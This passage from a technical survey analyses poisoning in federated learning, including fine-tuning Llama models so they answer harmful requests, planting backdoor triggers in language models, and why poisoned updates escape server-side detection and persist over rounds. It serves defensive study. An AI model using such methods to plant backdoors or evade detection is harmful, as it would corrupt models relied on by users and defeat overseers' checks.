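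Seven honest and three malicious clients fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for 100 rounds. In one pairing of datasets, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely, as scored by an automated judge, fell from 66% to 26%. Its score on a standard helpfulness test fell only from 4.19 to 4.14 out of 10. The best of six robust aggregation rules raised the safe share to only 28%. In a separate run with five datasets, the cosine similarities between updates showed no clusters, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients. Ye and colleagues suggest that the updates are alike because training on either honest or malicious examples leads the model to answer directly and in detail.

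Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, found the same weakness in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. On one pairing of datasets, the safe share fell from 76% to 21% with two of ten clients malicious and to 15% with three. With three malicious clients, none of seven existing defences raised it above 21%, but their simple classifier, trained beforehand on updates labelled honest or malicious, raised it to 66–77%. The poison evidently leaves a trace in the parameters that ordinary comparisons between clients miss.

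A server can't always train such a classifier, because it may not know what poison to expect. Tao and colleagues trained theirs on updates made with different examples from the same sources of harmful text that the attackers used. The classifier also needs every client to start from the same random values, may not work on a different base model, and becomes less precise as the global model changes.

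Poisoned data can also enter through honest clients that collect text from the public. Zhao, Hu and Liu used the word "Firstly" as a trigger and added a malicious link to the answers. When these examples made up 10% of the data and were spread over all ten clients, the backdoor worked at least 94% of the time. Krum and FreqFed, which examines the frequency patterns in updates, kept the backdoor's success rate near zero while fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data. Both failed once most clients held it, because they work by singling out a minority of unusual updates.

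In *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the same group used a subtler trigger, rewriting questions in the style of the Bible. They poisoned 10% of the data on each of the 25 clients, and without a defence the trigger worked more than 92% of the time on each of four question sets. Robust aggregation usually made little difference, but on one set five aggregation rules reduced the trigger's success rate to between 8 and 20%. Checking the data on the clients worked much better. Each client computed a separate gradient for every example and removed the examples whose gradients formed a suspicious group, which caught 92 to 100% of the poison across four kinds of trigger. This protects honest clients from bad data, but a malicious client would skip the check.

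*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for clients whose updates are too similar. Malicious clients training the same backdoor share a goal, so their updates tend to be more alike than those of honest clients, which learn from different data. FedGraph links clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and excludes those whose position in the resulting network doesn't fit the majority. With ten clients, up to four of them malicious, it detected 95.5% of attackers with a false alarm rate of 2.3%. FreqFed detected 23% with a false alarm rate of 52%, and FLAME, another defence that groups similar updates, detected 16% with a false alarm rate of 50%. Both did worse than random flagging, which would detect about half the attackers at the same false alarm rates.

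The result is promising but comes from favourable conditions. The attackers multiplied their updates by 1.2, so this wasn't pure data poisoning, although scaling doesn't change an update's direction. Detection fell to 85% when clients' data were very uneven, and the method may miss a lone attacker, whose update has no other malicious updates to resemble. The evidence that FedGraph preserves the model's usefulness is weak, because the undefended model used for comparison predicted text worse than picking each word fragment at random.

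### What a server can observe

| Possible sign | Untargeted poisoning | Targeted poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Falls, but the server doesn't know what clean training would have given | Barely changes if the chosen inputs are rare |
| Accuracy by class | May fall in many classes | Falls clearly only if the attacker targets a whole class |
| Accuracy on the chosen inputs | No particular inputs to test | Falls sharply, but the server doesn't know which inputs to test |
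| Parameter vectors | Move further from honest ones as the harm grows | Mostly reflect ordinary learning, though attackers with a common goal may agree unusually closely |

The signs of a backdoor in the updates can also fade while the backdoor remains in the model. Zhao, Hu and Liu found that the backdoor part of the global update grew quickly relative to the rest, peaked and then declined. Once the model has learned the trigger, the poisoned examples cause little error and so hardly change the weights. A server that starts checking late may therefore receive ordinary-looking updates from clients that have already planted a backdoor. The researchers could track the decline only because they knew which clients had poisoned data.

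A server is more likely to detect edge-case attacks if it adds unusual inputs, such as old handwriting or rare aircraft, to its test set. This doesn't help against an arbitrary trigger, which the server would have to guess.

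## Why one round of parameter vectors reveals little

A server that can't guess which inputs to test can still examine the parameter vectors, but those from a single round contain little evidence of realistic poison. Training on nearly genuine data produces an update close to an honest one, and honest updates often differ from one another by more than the poison changes an update.

### How far poisoned data can move an update

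The gradient of an example is a list of slopes, one per weight, that gives the rate at which the error on that example changes as each weight changes. A client that takes one training step on all its data returns

update = −η × (average gradient over the client's data)

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Clients usually take several steps, each on a small batch. If the steps are short, the gradient changes little along the way, and the update is roughly this expression times the number of steps.

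The Wasserstein-1 distance, W, measures how far poisoned data is from clean data. It is the smallest average distance between partners that any pairing of poisoned examples with clean ones can achieve. Labels count as part of the example, so a dog photo labelled "cat" is some distance from the same photo labelled "dog".

Now suppose that gradients change smoothly with the example, so that moving an example by a distance d changes its gradient by at most L × d for some constant L. Averaging over the best pairing gives

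‖average poisoned gradient − average clean gradient‖ ≤ L × W

*Personalized Federated Learning* (2020) uses this inequality to limit how much honest clients' gradients differ, but it holds for any two datasets. *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (2026) equivalently defines W as the largest difference between the two datasets' averages that any function with slope at most 1 can produce. So if a client poisons only a share λ of its data, W and therefore the bound are λ times what they would be if it poisoned all of its data.

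After one step, a poisoned update lies within ηLW of the update that clean data would have produced. If malicious clients hold a share m of the round's data, plain averaging puts the global model within mηLW of its clean position. For example, if they hold 5% of the data and poison a fifth of it, the global model can shift at most 1% as far as a fully poisoned update could. Both limits contain W, so an attacker that makes its data more realistic lowers the limit on the harm to the global model as well as on the trace in its update. This fits the trade-off that Sun and colleagues measured on pictures of clothing.

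The bound can be high, though. In feature collision, changing a few pixels moves the network's representation of an image a long way, so L is large. An image can therefore look real to a person and still produce an unusual gradient. The bound also limits how far the parameters move in a round but doesn't directly limit the loss of accuracy, because a small shift in the right direction can change the model's answers a lot.

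### The spread among honest clients

The same inequality applies to an honest client whose data differ from the pool. A client that trains on only two of the ten digits may be much further from the average than one that trains on slightly blurred copies of all ten.

Nguyen and colleagues separate two sources of spread. The first is noise within a client, which arises because each batch is a small random sample of the client's data. This noise tends to increase with more classes, larger inputs and classes that resemble one another. The second is real differences between clients, which grow when their labels are unevenly distributed, their datasets are tiny or their users differ. Larger batches reduce the noise but not the differences between clients.

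Training noise alone can make honest clients' parameters diverge. In *FedMID*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) gave five clients the same CIFAR-10 photos and starting weights, and varied only the order of the examples. The clients' parameters moved further apart with each pass through the data, while a measure of how the models represented test images barely changed. The researchers then trained ten clients, including two malicious ones that flipped labels. As training went on, the distance among honest clients grew relative to the distance between honest and malicious ones, which made the malicious clients harder to identify.

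Differences between honest clients can hide even crude poison. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Peng, Li and colleagues trained ten clients, one of which relabelled every digit b as 9 − b. They compared the poisoned gradient's distance from the honest average with that of the farthest honest gradient. The two distances were close when each client held a single digit, and also for a small network trained on CIFAR-10. One class per client is an extreme split, but realistic poison should also move the gradient less than flipping every label does.

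Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) warn in *GShield* that poisoned updates can pass distance-based tests when data is strongly non-IID. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) warns that such tests also often flag honest clients under these conditions.

The large number of parameters also makes poison harder to detect. Take the digit recogniser with 199,210 weights, and suppose that honest updates vary around their average independently in each weight, with a standard deviation of one unit. By Pythagoras' theorem, a typical honest update is √199,210 ≈ 446.3 units from the average, and this distance varies between clients with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Poison that shifts an update by 18 units raises the typical distance to only about 446.7, an increase of half a standard deviation. The same shift would be 18 standard deviations if the server measured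 only along its direction, but the server doesn't have that direction. Real updates vary much more in some directions than in others, so the exact figures depend on the model and the data.

### A test with one score per client

Suppose the server reduces each update to one score, such as its distance from the average. Scores for honest updates follow N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for poisoned updates follow N(0.5, 1), the same curve shifted up by half a standard deviation, as in the digit recogniser. The server flags every score above some threshold.

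For a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold has to be 1.645. A poisoned score exceeds it when its random part exceeds 1.145, which happens about 13% of the time. With 90 honest and 10 malicious clients, the server can expect 4.5 false alarms and 1.3 catches. Other thresholds give:

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Honest clients flagged | Malicious clients flagged | Malicious share of those flagged |
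|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 3% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 27% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 13% | 4.5 | 1.3 | 22% |
| 0.84 | 20% | 37% | 18 | 3.7 | 17% |
| 0 | 50% | 69% | 45 | 6.9 | 13% |

At every threshold in the table, most of the flagged clients are honest. No other rule based on this score catches more poisoning at the same false alarm rate, because the higher a client's score, the more likely poisoning is. To do better, the server needs a more informative score or more scores per client, for example from many rounds. A cruder attack that raised the average score by 3 instead of 0.5 would be caught 91% of the time at the 5% threshold.

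In the example, false alarms fall on honest clients at random, which understates the problem for some of them. In a real system, an honest client with rare data would probably get a high score every time.

### A floor under the error

A better test can't remove this difficulty entirely. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that when some clients are malicious and honest clients differ, no training method can guarantee an error below a certain level.

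Their argument uses a model with a single parameter, x. Suppose nine of ten clients have data that fit best at x = 0 and the tenth has data that fit best at x = 1. Each client's error is half the squared distance from its preferred value. If the tenth client is honest, the best compromise is x = 0.1. If it is malicious, only the other nine count and the best value is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to give the same answer in both. That answer will be at least 0.05 from the best value in one of them, which gives an excess error of at least 0.05²/2 = 0.00125.

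In general, the floor in this construction is

excess error ≥ m × ζ² / (8c)

Here m is the malicious share of clients and c is the curvature of the error, which is 1 in the example. The spread ζ², which is 0.1 in the example, is an upper limit on the average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean. The published proof has 4 in place of 8, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but with either constant the floor grows in proportion to both m and ζ². Longer training doesn't lower the floor, because a malicious client can keep behaving exactly like an honest client with unusual data.

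The tenth client only has to train on data that favour x = 1, so data poisoning is enough. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves a floor of the same order for clients that poison their data but otherwise follow the rules. It also shows that a robust method can get close to this floor even when malicious clients send whatever they like. By this worst-case measure, model poisoning gains the attacker little over data poisoning.

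Model poisoning does have an advantage over data poisoning by another measure, which is how strongly the trained model can depend on a single honest example. This dependence limits how well the model carries over to new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with f malicious clients out of n, the dependence grows like f/(n − f) under data poisoning. Under model poisoning, it grows at least like √(f/(n − 2f)) once a third of clients are malicious. For 40 malicious clients out of 100, these expressions are 0.67 and 1.41, before constant factors. The dependence is weaker under data poisoning partly because the attacker has to choose a dataset before training starts.

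The floor depends on several assumptions:

- The server has no independent way to tell who is honest, such as trusted data of its own or an inspection of the clients.
- The malicious share and the spread among honest clients are both above zero. If either is zero, the floor is zero too.
- The error curves like a bowl with one lowest point, which isn't true of deep networks. The proof needs only one hard case of this kind, so a particular real system may do better.
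- A single limit ζ² on the spread holds for every possible setting of the parameters.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) showed in *Robust Distributed Learning* that the last assumption can fail even when the model is a straight line. They let the permitted spread grow with the average gradient, as G² + B² × ‖average gradient‖². Guarantees then become impossible once the malicious share of clients reaches 1/(2 + B²), which is half if B = 0 but only 10% if B² = 8. Below that share, the worst-case error still has a floor, which rises as B grows.

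Karimireddy and colleagues also describe an exception to their own result. If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data perfectly, all honest gradients shrink to zero at the best solution. Honest clients' gradients then become more alike as training goes on, and an attacker who keeps pushing in a different direction stands out. They prove that training can then reach the best solution, provided that B² multiplied by the malicious share is small enough. With 10% of clients malicious, B² has to be below 1/6 even if a constant that describes the aggregation rule is as low as 1. The exception also doesn't apply when two honest users label the same sentence differently, since no model can fit both labels.

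The floor and the escape both concern the average error on honest clients' data, so they have little bearing on backdoors. A model can reach the lowest possible average error and still give the attacker's answer on inputs that no honest client holds.

Untargeted poison does less unavoidable harm when the poisoned data are realistic. Peng and colleagues assume that a poisoned gradient lies at most A from the honest average and an honest one at most ξ. The squared gradient that remains after training, which measures how far the model is from a best solution, then has a lower bound proportional to m² × min(A², ξ²). Realistic data keep A small, which keeps this bound low. When A is no larger than ξ, plain averaging already comes within a constant factor of the bound, so a server has little to gain in the worst case from discarding outliers.

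### The cost of excluding honest clients

If the server in the worked example excludes every client it flags at the 5% threshold, the malicious share of the remaining clients falls from 10% to 9.3%. The server also loses 4.5 of its 90 honest clients. This loss is modest if those clients are a random sample, but it can be serious if they are the only ones with a certain kind of data.

Karimireddy and colleagues measured such a loss without any malicious clients. They unbalanced a set of handwritten digits so that the most common digit appeared about 500 times as often as the rarest, and divided the images so that clients held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while Krum reached 89.9%. Taking the median of each parameter gave 80.4%, and the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, gave 82.6%. The models trained with these last three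 methods had learned only the two or three most common digits. Their accuracy was still above 80% because the test images were just as unbalanced.

Much of this loss is avoidable. When the server first averaged the updates in random pairs, the geometric median recovered to 97.3% and Krum to 93.3%. A rule that shortens long updates instead of discarding them kept 98.8% without pairing. This suggests that a server with weak evidence should limit a suspicious client's influence before it considers removing the client.

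Rare data often belong to particular groups of people. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports experiments by Touat and colleagues in which standard robust methods filtered out honest clients with rare data, especially those from minority groups. The model then works less well for these groups, and they cannot correct it because the server ignores their updates. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) also describes harm to the client itself, through a damaged reputation, exclusion from later projects and lost payments where participants are paid. Clients who expect such treatment may stop taking part, which leaves the server with less varied data.

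An attacker can also exploit a server's preference for typical updates. In another experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues, five of 25 clients copied one honest client's update, so none of their updates was abnormal. With non-IID data, accuracy was 92.7% under plain averaging but 64.3% under the parameter-by-parameter median and 37.3% under Krum. A client that controls only its data can't copy an update, but it could probably achieve part of the same effect by training on genuine data of a kind that is already common.

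## How a small bias builds up from round to round

Averaging dilutes a poisoned update but doesn't remove it, so the global model still shifts slightly. Clients in the next round start from this shifted model, and any malicious clients among them shift it further. Honest clients undo part of the shift by training the model to fit their own data. The damage grows as long as the poison adds more in each round than honest training undoes.

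### A push and a partial correction

The attack effect is the difference between the global model and the model that the same training would have produced without poisoning. Let e(t) be its size after round t. A simple model of its growth is

e(t) = a × e(t−1) + b

Here b is the shift that the poison adds in each round, after averaging, and a is the share of the existing effect that survives a round of training. Starting from zero with b = 0.1, the effect grows as follows:

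| Round | a = 0.5 | a = 0.95 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.28 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.99 | 10.00 |

Suppose accuracy falls visibly once the effect reaches 1.0. With a = 0.95, this happens in round 14, even though the attacker did the same thing in that round as in round 1. With a = 1, honest training corrects none of the effect, so it grows linearly and reaches 1.0 in round 10. With a = 0.5, the effect never reaches 1.0.

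The effect after t rounds is b(1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a), which levels off at b/(1 − a) when a is below 1. With b = 0.1, that limit is 2.0 for a = 0.95 and 0.2 for a = 0.5. When the limit is close to the point of visible damage, a small change in b can change the delay a lot. With a = 0.95, the effect reaches 1.0 in round 6 if b = 0.2, in round 14 if b = 0.1 and in round 35 if b = 0.06. If b = 0.05, it never reaches 1.0. Halving the number of malicious clients could therefore prevent visible damage instead of delaying it.

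Both numbers come from ordinary features of training. Suppose that the error curves like a bowl with curvature c in every direction, that clients take one step per round with learning rate η, and that poisoning changes the malicious clients' average gradient by a fixed amount d. If those clients hold a share m of the data, then

a = 1 − ηc and b = ηmd

and the effect levels off at md/c. More realistic data have a smaller d, which lowers the limit. A shallower bowl raises it, because honest gradients then do little to pull the model back. The learning rate cancels out, so it changes how fast the effect builds up but not where it stops. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) proves a more general result of this kind: with a constant bias in the gradients, training gets only to within some neighbourhood of a solution, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the bias.

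*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, reports a matching pattern for the server learning rate, the factor by which the server multiplies the average update before applying it. When the rate was high, the backdoor faded quickly after the attack stopped. Lowering the rate made the backdoor last longer but also slowed the model's learning.

*Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes an experiment that measured the success of a pure data poisoning attack after each of 50 rounds. Ten clients took part in every round, training a model to recognise simple sketches. They trained only its last layer, so the error has a single valley, as in the simple model. Malicious clients relabelled their circles as donuts. When three clients holding 64% of all circles did this, the model misclassified 11.8% of test circles as donuts after round 40 and 12.6% after round 50, compared with 0.6% without an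 attack. The effect was still growing but had almost levelled off. Five malicious clients had no effect when they held half of all the data but only 21% of the circles.

A backdoor grew more slowly. Five of the ten clients added a white pattern to a fifth of their sketches and labelled them "donut". The trigger worked on 27.3% of test sketches after round 40 and on 31.3% after round 50, while ordinary accuracy ended about half a percentage point below that of the clean run. Even when all ten clients poisoned their data this way, the trigger didn't reach 50% success until round 38. The experiment shows a delay of tens of rounds without any tampering with updates. However, the poison isn't realistic, because the labels are wrong, and the shares of malicious clients are very high.

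### Directions that honest training leaves alone

A single number a can't describe a real network, because honest training corrects some changes to the weights much faster than others. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, worked out the full version. (They are not the group that built PCDM.) Write δ(t) for the attack effect as a vector with one entry per weight. In a round without malicious clients,

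δ(t) ≈ average over clients of [(I − ηH_last) … (I − ηH_2)(I − ηH_1)] × δ(t−1)

The product has one factor for each training step. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the client's error at that step, and it describes how the slope for each weight changes as any of the weights changes. A round with malicious clients adds a new push, so this is the same recursion with a matrix in place of the number a.

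Along a direction in which the error has curvature h, each step multiplies the attack effect by 1 − ηh. In the experiments with Fashion-MNIST, the clothing pictures, each client held 600 images and trained in batches of 32 with η = 0.01, which makes about 19 steps per round. If every client had the same curvature, honest training would leave this much of an earlier attack:

| Curvature h | Left after 1 round | Left after 10 rounds |
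|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | less than 0.1% |
| 1 | 83% | 15% |
| 0.27 | 95% | 60% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The value a = 0.95 in the earlier example therefore corresponds to a fairly flat direction. If h is exactly zero, honest clients never correct the effect, and repeated pushes add up without limit as long as the surface stays flat.

The curvature can also be negative, and honest training then enlarges the effect. *Can Quantum Federated Learning Withstand Circuit-Level Backdoors?* (Mathur, Ruknuddin and Gupta, 2026) allows for this in a recursion of the same form for models that include a quantum circuit. In that recursion, a is 1 + βL, where β is the server learning rate and L is an upper limit on the error's curvature. The recursion gives only an upper bound, which soon becomes too loose to use. With βL = 0.05 and b = 0.1, the bound is 3.3 after 20 rounds but about 260 after 100.

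Honest clients' error is flat in a direction if moving the weights that way barely changes the model's answers on their data. A backdoor can lie in a flat direction because honest clients hold no images with the trigger. General damage mostly can't, because a change that leaves the error on honest clients' data the same should also do little harm on test images of the same kind. Flat directions therefore help to explain why targeted poison lasts, but an attacker that wants to lower overall accuracy has to work against honest training and keep adding poison. The distinction is imperfect because a direction that is flat on the training images may not be flat on new ones, and a long enough series of small moves can leave the flat region.

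Sun, Li and colleagues tested their explanation with 100 clients, five of them malicious, training on Fashion-MNIST. The malicious clients trained partly on images with wrong labels. A client that controls only its data could roughly imitate this by mixing good and bad examples. In ten of the first 93 rounds, all five malicious clients joined five honest ones, and in the other rounds ten honest clients trained alone. After each attack, the researchers multiplied the attack effect by the honest clients' Hessians in the next round. A result near zero means the effect lies in flat directions. For the first attack, in round 5, the result was 3.56, and the model soon stopped giving the attacker's answers. For the nine later attacks, it was between 0.00 and 0.07, and the wrong answers persisted until the next attack.

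This comparison is weaker than it looks. Only one attack had a large value, and it came early in training, when the whole model was changing quickly and might have lost the effect anyway. A small value can also mean that the attack had little effect to begin with.

A second test is more convincing because it changed the supposed cause. The researchers added a penalty to the malicious clients' training that pushed the attack's effect into flat directions. The value for round 5 fell from 3.56 to 1.06, those for rounds 60 and 67 fell from 0.05 and 0.07 to 0.00, and all three attacks lasted longer. A client that controls only its data couldn't add this penalty, but its poison may still end up in flat directions by chance. The server can't check for this because computing a Hessian requires the clients' data, so Sun, Li and colleagues designed a repair method that runs on the clients.

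They also found that the effects of attacks lasted longer on non-IID data. When the server combined updates by taking the median of each parameter, the effect of an attack with ten mislabelled images faded after five rounds on IID clothing pictures and seven on non-IID ones. On CIFAR-10, it faded after six and eight rounds, respectively. They explain that a client with only a few classes trains only part of the network, which leaves more directions flat. This can explain only part of the difference, because a direction that is flat for one client may be steep for another in the same round, and the average then still shrinks the effect.

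If a backdoor's effect fades faster in steep directions than in others, the backdoor should weaken quickly at first and then slowly. Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) observed this in *STAIN-FL*, in a model that four agencies trained to spot crimes in surveillance video. One agency relabelled crimes filmed in low light as normal, and also masked and enlarged its update, so this was partly model poisoning. In the most persistent of 20 configurations, the share of low-light crimes that the model missed fell below 40% within 20 rounds of the last attack and below 30% by round 40. It did not stay below 25% until round 250, and it never settled below 20% in the remaining 669 rounds. If the share of missed crimes were proportional to the attack effect and *a* were a single number, the step from 30% to 25% would have taken at most about 25 rounds.

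Part of this long tail may be ordinary error, because even a clean model misses some crimes in the dark. Kaur and colleagues don't include that miss rate in their tables.

### Pushes that add up and pushes that cancel

The simple recursion also applies only when every push has the same direction. If each push has length b and honest training corrects nothing, T pushes in the same direction move the model by T × b, while T pushes in random directions move it by only about √T × b because most of them cancel. After 100 rounds, the model has moved 100b in the first case and about 10b in the second. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.1, the effect of consistent pushes levels off at 2.0, while the effect of random pushes typically stays around 0.3.

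Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that several well-known attacks are weakened because their malicious updates partly cancel out across rounds. The final global model is the initial one plus the sum of all the rounds' combined updates, so an attack that raises a weight in one round and lowers it in the next undoes part of its own effect. They measured the flipping rate, the share of entries in a malicious update whose sign differs from that of the round before.

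The test used handwritten digits and 1,200 genuine clients, plus 240 fake ones controlled by the attacker. The server combined the updates with trimmed mean. The MPAF attack pushes the global model towards a randomly chosen model, and its flipping rate was always above 35%. The Fang attack recalculates its update each round to disrupt that round's average as much as possible. Its flipping rate was about 10% for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, when the global model made many errors. The rate was above 40% in roughly the last 1,500 rounds, and the final model was accurate.

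A rough calculation shows how much these rates matter. Suppose that each entry of the push has a fixed size and flips its sign with the same probability in every round, independently of the other rounds. After 100 rounds the model has typically moved this far:

| Chance of a flip per round | Distance moved, in single pushes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 40% | 12 |
| 50% (random signs) | 10 |

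At 10% the attack keeps nearly a third of its possible effect, and at 40% it does little better than random noise.

Xie and colleagues built PoisonedFL, an attack that picks a random sign for every weight at the start and keeps it throughout. It adjusts only the size of the malicious updates, to avoid rejection by the server. In 29 of 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation method, it left the global model close to random guessing or worse. Keeping the signs fixed seems to account for much of this. When the researchers replaced the adjustable scaling with a huge fixed one, the attack did about as well against the median, trimmed mean and norm-bounding, but much worse against methods that reject whole updates, such as Multi-Krum.

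PoisonedFL is a model poisoning attack that uses one fake client for every five genuine ones. A client that trains normally on poisoned data can't choose the signs of its updates, but reusing the same poisoned dataset still makes part of each update consistent. The order of the batches changes from round to round, so its effect mostly cancels out, while the difference between the poisoned and clean gradients keeps a similar direction. New images from the same generator would probably have much the same effect, since their average gradient would hardly change. Xie and colleagues note that an existing detector, FLDetector, relies on honest clients' updates being consistent over time because each client trains on the same local data. A client that trains honestly on a fixed poisoned dataset also produces consistent updates.

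The comparison has limits. PoisonedFL keeps pushing the model however bad it gets, whereas a data poisoner's push weakens as the model learns to fit the poisoned images. Training then settles on a compromise between the real and the poisoned data, and more rounds change the model little. Malicious clients with different datasets may also push the model in different directions, and *BackFed* reports that this makes it easier for the model to lose a backdoor. Clients that each train their own generator, as in PCDM, might have this problem too.

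Consistency also explains how poison can be invisible in one round and important later. Suppose the noise of honest training moves the global model by one unit per round in a random direction, and the poison moves it by 0.1 units per round in a fixed direction. If nothing corrects either movement, each has moved the model by about 10 units after 100 rounds. After 400 rounds, the poison has moved it by 40 units and the noise by only about 20.

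Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, turned this idea into a theorem about servers without memory. If the server treats the clients as interchangeable in every round, there are training problems on which the excess error stays at or above a level of order

m × σ² / c

where m is the malicious share, σ² is the variance of the noise in honest gradients and c is again the curvature. Unlike the floor from differences between honest clients, this one exists even when all clients' data are IID, and it can rise without limit as the bowl gets shallower. The theorem allows malicious clients to send anything, so realistic data poisoning may fall well short of it. A server that averages each client's updates over time can escape this floor, because the honest noise shrinks and a steady push doesn't.

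### Why accuracy falls later than the parameters move

So far, visible damage has begun at a fixed attack effect of 1.0, but in a real classifier the threshold differs for each input. The model computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest. An input's margin is the gap between its two highest scores. If the attack has changed no score by more than s, the model's answer can't change until s reaches half the margin, because at worst the highest score falls by s and the second highest rises by s. For example, if s grows by 0.02 per round, the answer for an image with a margin of 0.4 stays the same at least until round 10, and for an image with a margin of 4 at least until round 100, even though the parameters have been changing since round 1.

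Mathur, Ruknuddin and Gupta state a theorem that accuracy must fall once enough test inputs have margins of at most 2s, but their proof shows only that the answers on those inputs could change. The attack may widen some of the margins instead, and some changes will turn wrong answers into right ones. Their argument does reliably show that the share of answers that change can't exceed the share of inputs with margins that small.

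When many inputs have similar margins, accuracy can drop abruptly even though the parameters move smoothly. In *Federated Art Chase*, when all ten clients relabelled their circles, the share of test circles that the model misclassified as donuts first passed 50% in round 6 and 80% in round 7. FLTrust is a defence that limits each update's length and gives less weight to updates that differ in direction from one the server computes from clean data. It made the shift in each round smaller and delayed both crossings to round 9, but the final result was the same.

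A model's inner workings can also change substantially without much effect on its answers. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2025) describes an attack in which malicious clients alter the colours of their images. It measures the harm by comparing heat maps of the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. With half of the clients malicious, the similarity between the clean and poisoned models' heat maps on CIFAR-10 fell from 1.000 to 0.284 by round 50. The damage was greater at round 50 than at round 20, yet accuracy did not change noticeably. This is good evidence that drift can build up unnoticed, but it does not show that accuracy always falls later.

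Even when accuracy starts to fall, noise can hide the drop. Kaur and colleagues report that the accuracy of their video model normally varied by 2 to 3 percentage points from round to round under non-IID training, and they treated any drop below 5 points as stealthy. Averaging over rounds makes a small drop easier to detect, but it takes many rounds. If accuracy varies independently in each round with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the server needs about 50 rounds before a change and 50 after it to distinguish a 1-point drop from chance at the usual two-standard-error level. Clean training would also have changed the accuracy during those rounds.

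The build-up is slower still because the server samples clients. If poison arrives in only a share p of rounds, the attack effect settles around p × b/(1 − a) instead of b/(1 − a). In Tolpegin and colleagues' set-up, about 42% of rounds contain a malicious client. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.1, that lowers the long-run average from 2.0 to 0.84, and only an unlucky run of poisoned rounds pushes the effect above 1.0 temporarily. If a malicious client takes part in one round in 20, the average is 0.1, and about 64% of each push has faded by the time the next one arrives. This fits Shejwalkar and colleagues' finding that accuracy didn't collapse over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious.

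Sampling fewer clients per round doesn't protect the model if the malicious share is large. In the supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, varying the share of clients sampled from 1% to 100% had almost no effect on the attacks' success. With 240 fake clients among 1,440, even a 1% sample contains two or three of them on average, so the model receives malicious updates in nearly every round.

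## When poisoning starts, stops or waits

Instead of poisoning at a steady rate, as in most of the attacks so far, the attacker can stop halfway, start late or prepare the model for a sudden collapse. In experiments with flipped labels, poison in the last rounds does the most damage to the finished model, because honest clients have no time left to undo it. In research on "critical learning periods", faults in the first rounds cause lasting harm, but these are a different kind of fault, so the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to.

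### Early and late label flipping

Tolpegin and colleagues split their 200-round runs at round 75, when accuracy had begun to level off. In some runs, malicious clients took part only before that point, and in others only after it. The researchers measured recall, the share of test images from the attacked class that the model classifies correctly.

Early poisoning lowered recall while it lasted, but recall recovered soon after round 75 and ended close to its level in a clean run. In a few CIFAR-10 runs, recovery took 50 to 100 extra rounds. With late poisoning, final recall on CIFAR-10 was about 10% lower than without an attack.

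The late damage came and went quickly. Recall fell sharply in rounds with many malicious clients and returned to normal once fewer took part. When a round had three or four more malicious clients than the one before, recall could fall by 40 to 60 points, and it could rise by as much when the number dropped again. The finished model therefore depended heavily on which clients the server happened to draw in the last round. These are the final recall figures, in percent, averaged over ten runs:

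| Label flip | Malicious client in the last round | Only honest clients in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Plane to bird | 73.9 | 82.5 |
| Car to truck | 77.3 | 89.4 |
| Dog to cat | 57.5 | 73.1 |
| Trousers to dress | 84.3 | 96.3 |
| Coat to shirt | 51.5 | 89.6 |
| Shirt to T-shirt | 49.8 | 73.2 |

An attacker can get its devices selected more often by keeping them available when honest ones are not. Gboard, for example, trains only on phones that are charging and on Wi-Fi, which rules out many honest phones during the day. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by raising the chance that each selected client was malicious to 60–90%. When at least 10% of all clients were malicious, the average loss of recall after round 75 could exceed 20 points.

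These swings look too rapid for a slow build-up. Honest clients hold plenty of correctly labelled images of the attacked class, so their updates remove most of the poisoning's effect within a round or two. Each malicious client also has a lot of influence in the rounds it joins, because its update makes up a fifth of the five-client average.

Wei and colleagues poisoned the car class in CIFAR-10 during either the first 120 or the last 60 of 200 training rounds. Only 10% of clients were malicious, but each update had a 60 to 90% chance of coming from one of them. Clean training after round 120 repaired the damage from the early attack, but the late attack left the final model worse at recognising cars.

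The difference between the early and late attacks reflects how fast honest training repairs the model more than when the model is vulnerable, because the early attack had 80 clean rounds in which to fade and the late one had none. Suppose that each poisoned round adds 0.1 to the attack effect and honest training removes 5% of the effect per round. The early attack then leaves an effect of 0.03 at round 200 and the late one leaves 1.9, even though the poison is equally strong in both. If honest training removed nothing, the early attack would leave 12 and the late one 6. A fairer test would allow the same number of clean rounds after each attack.

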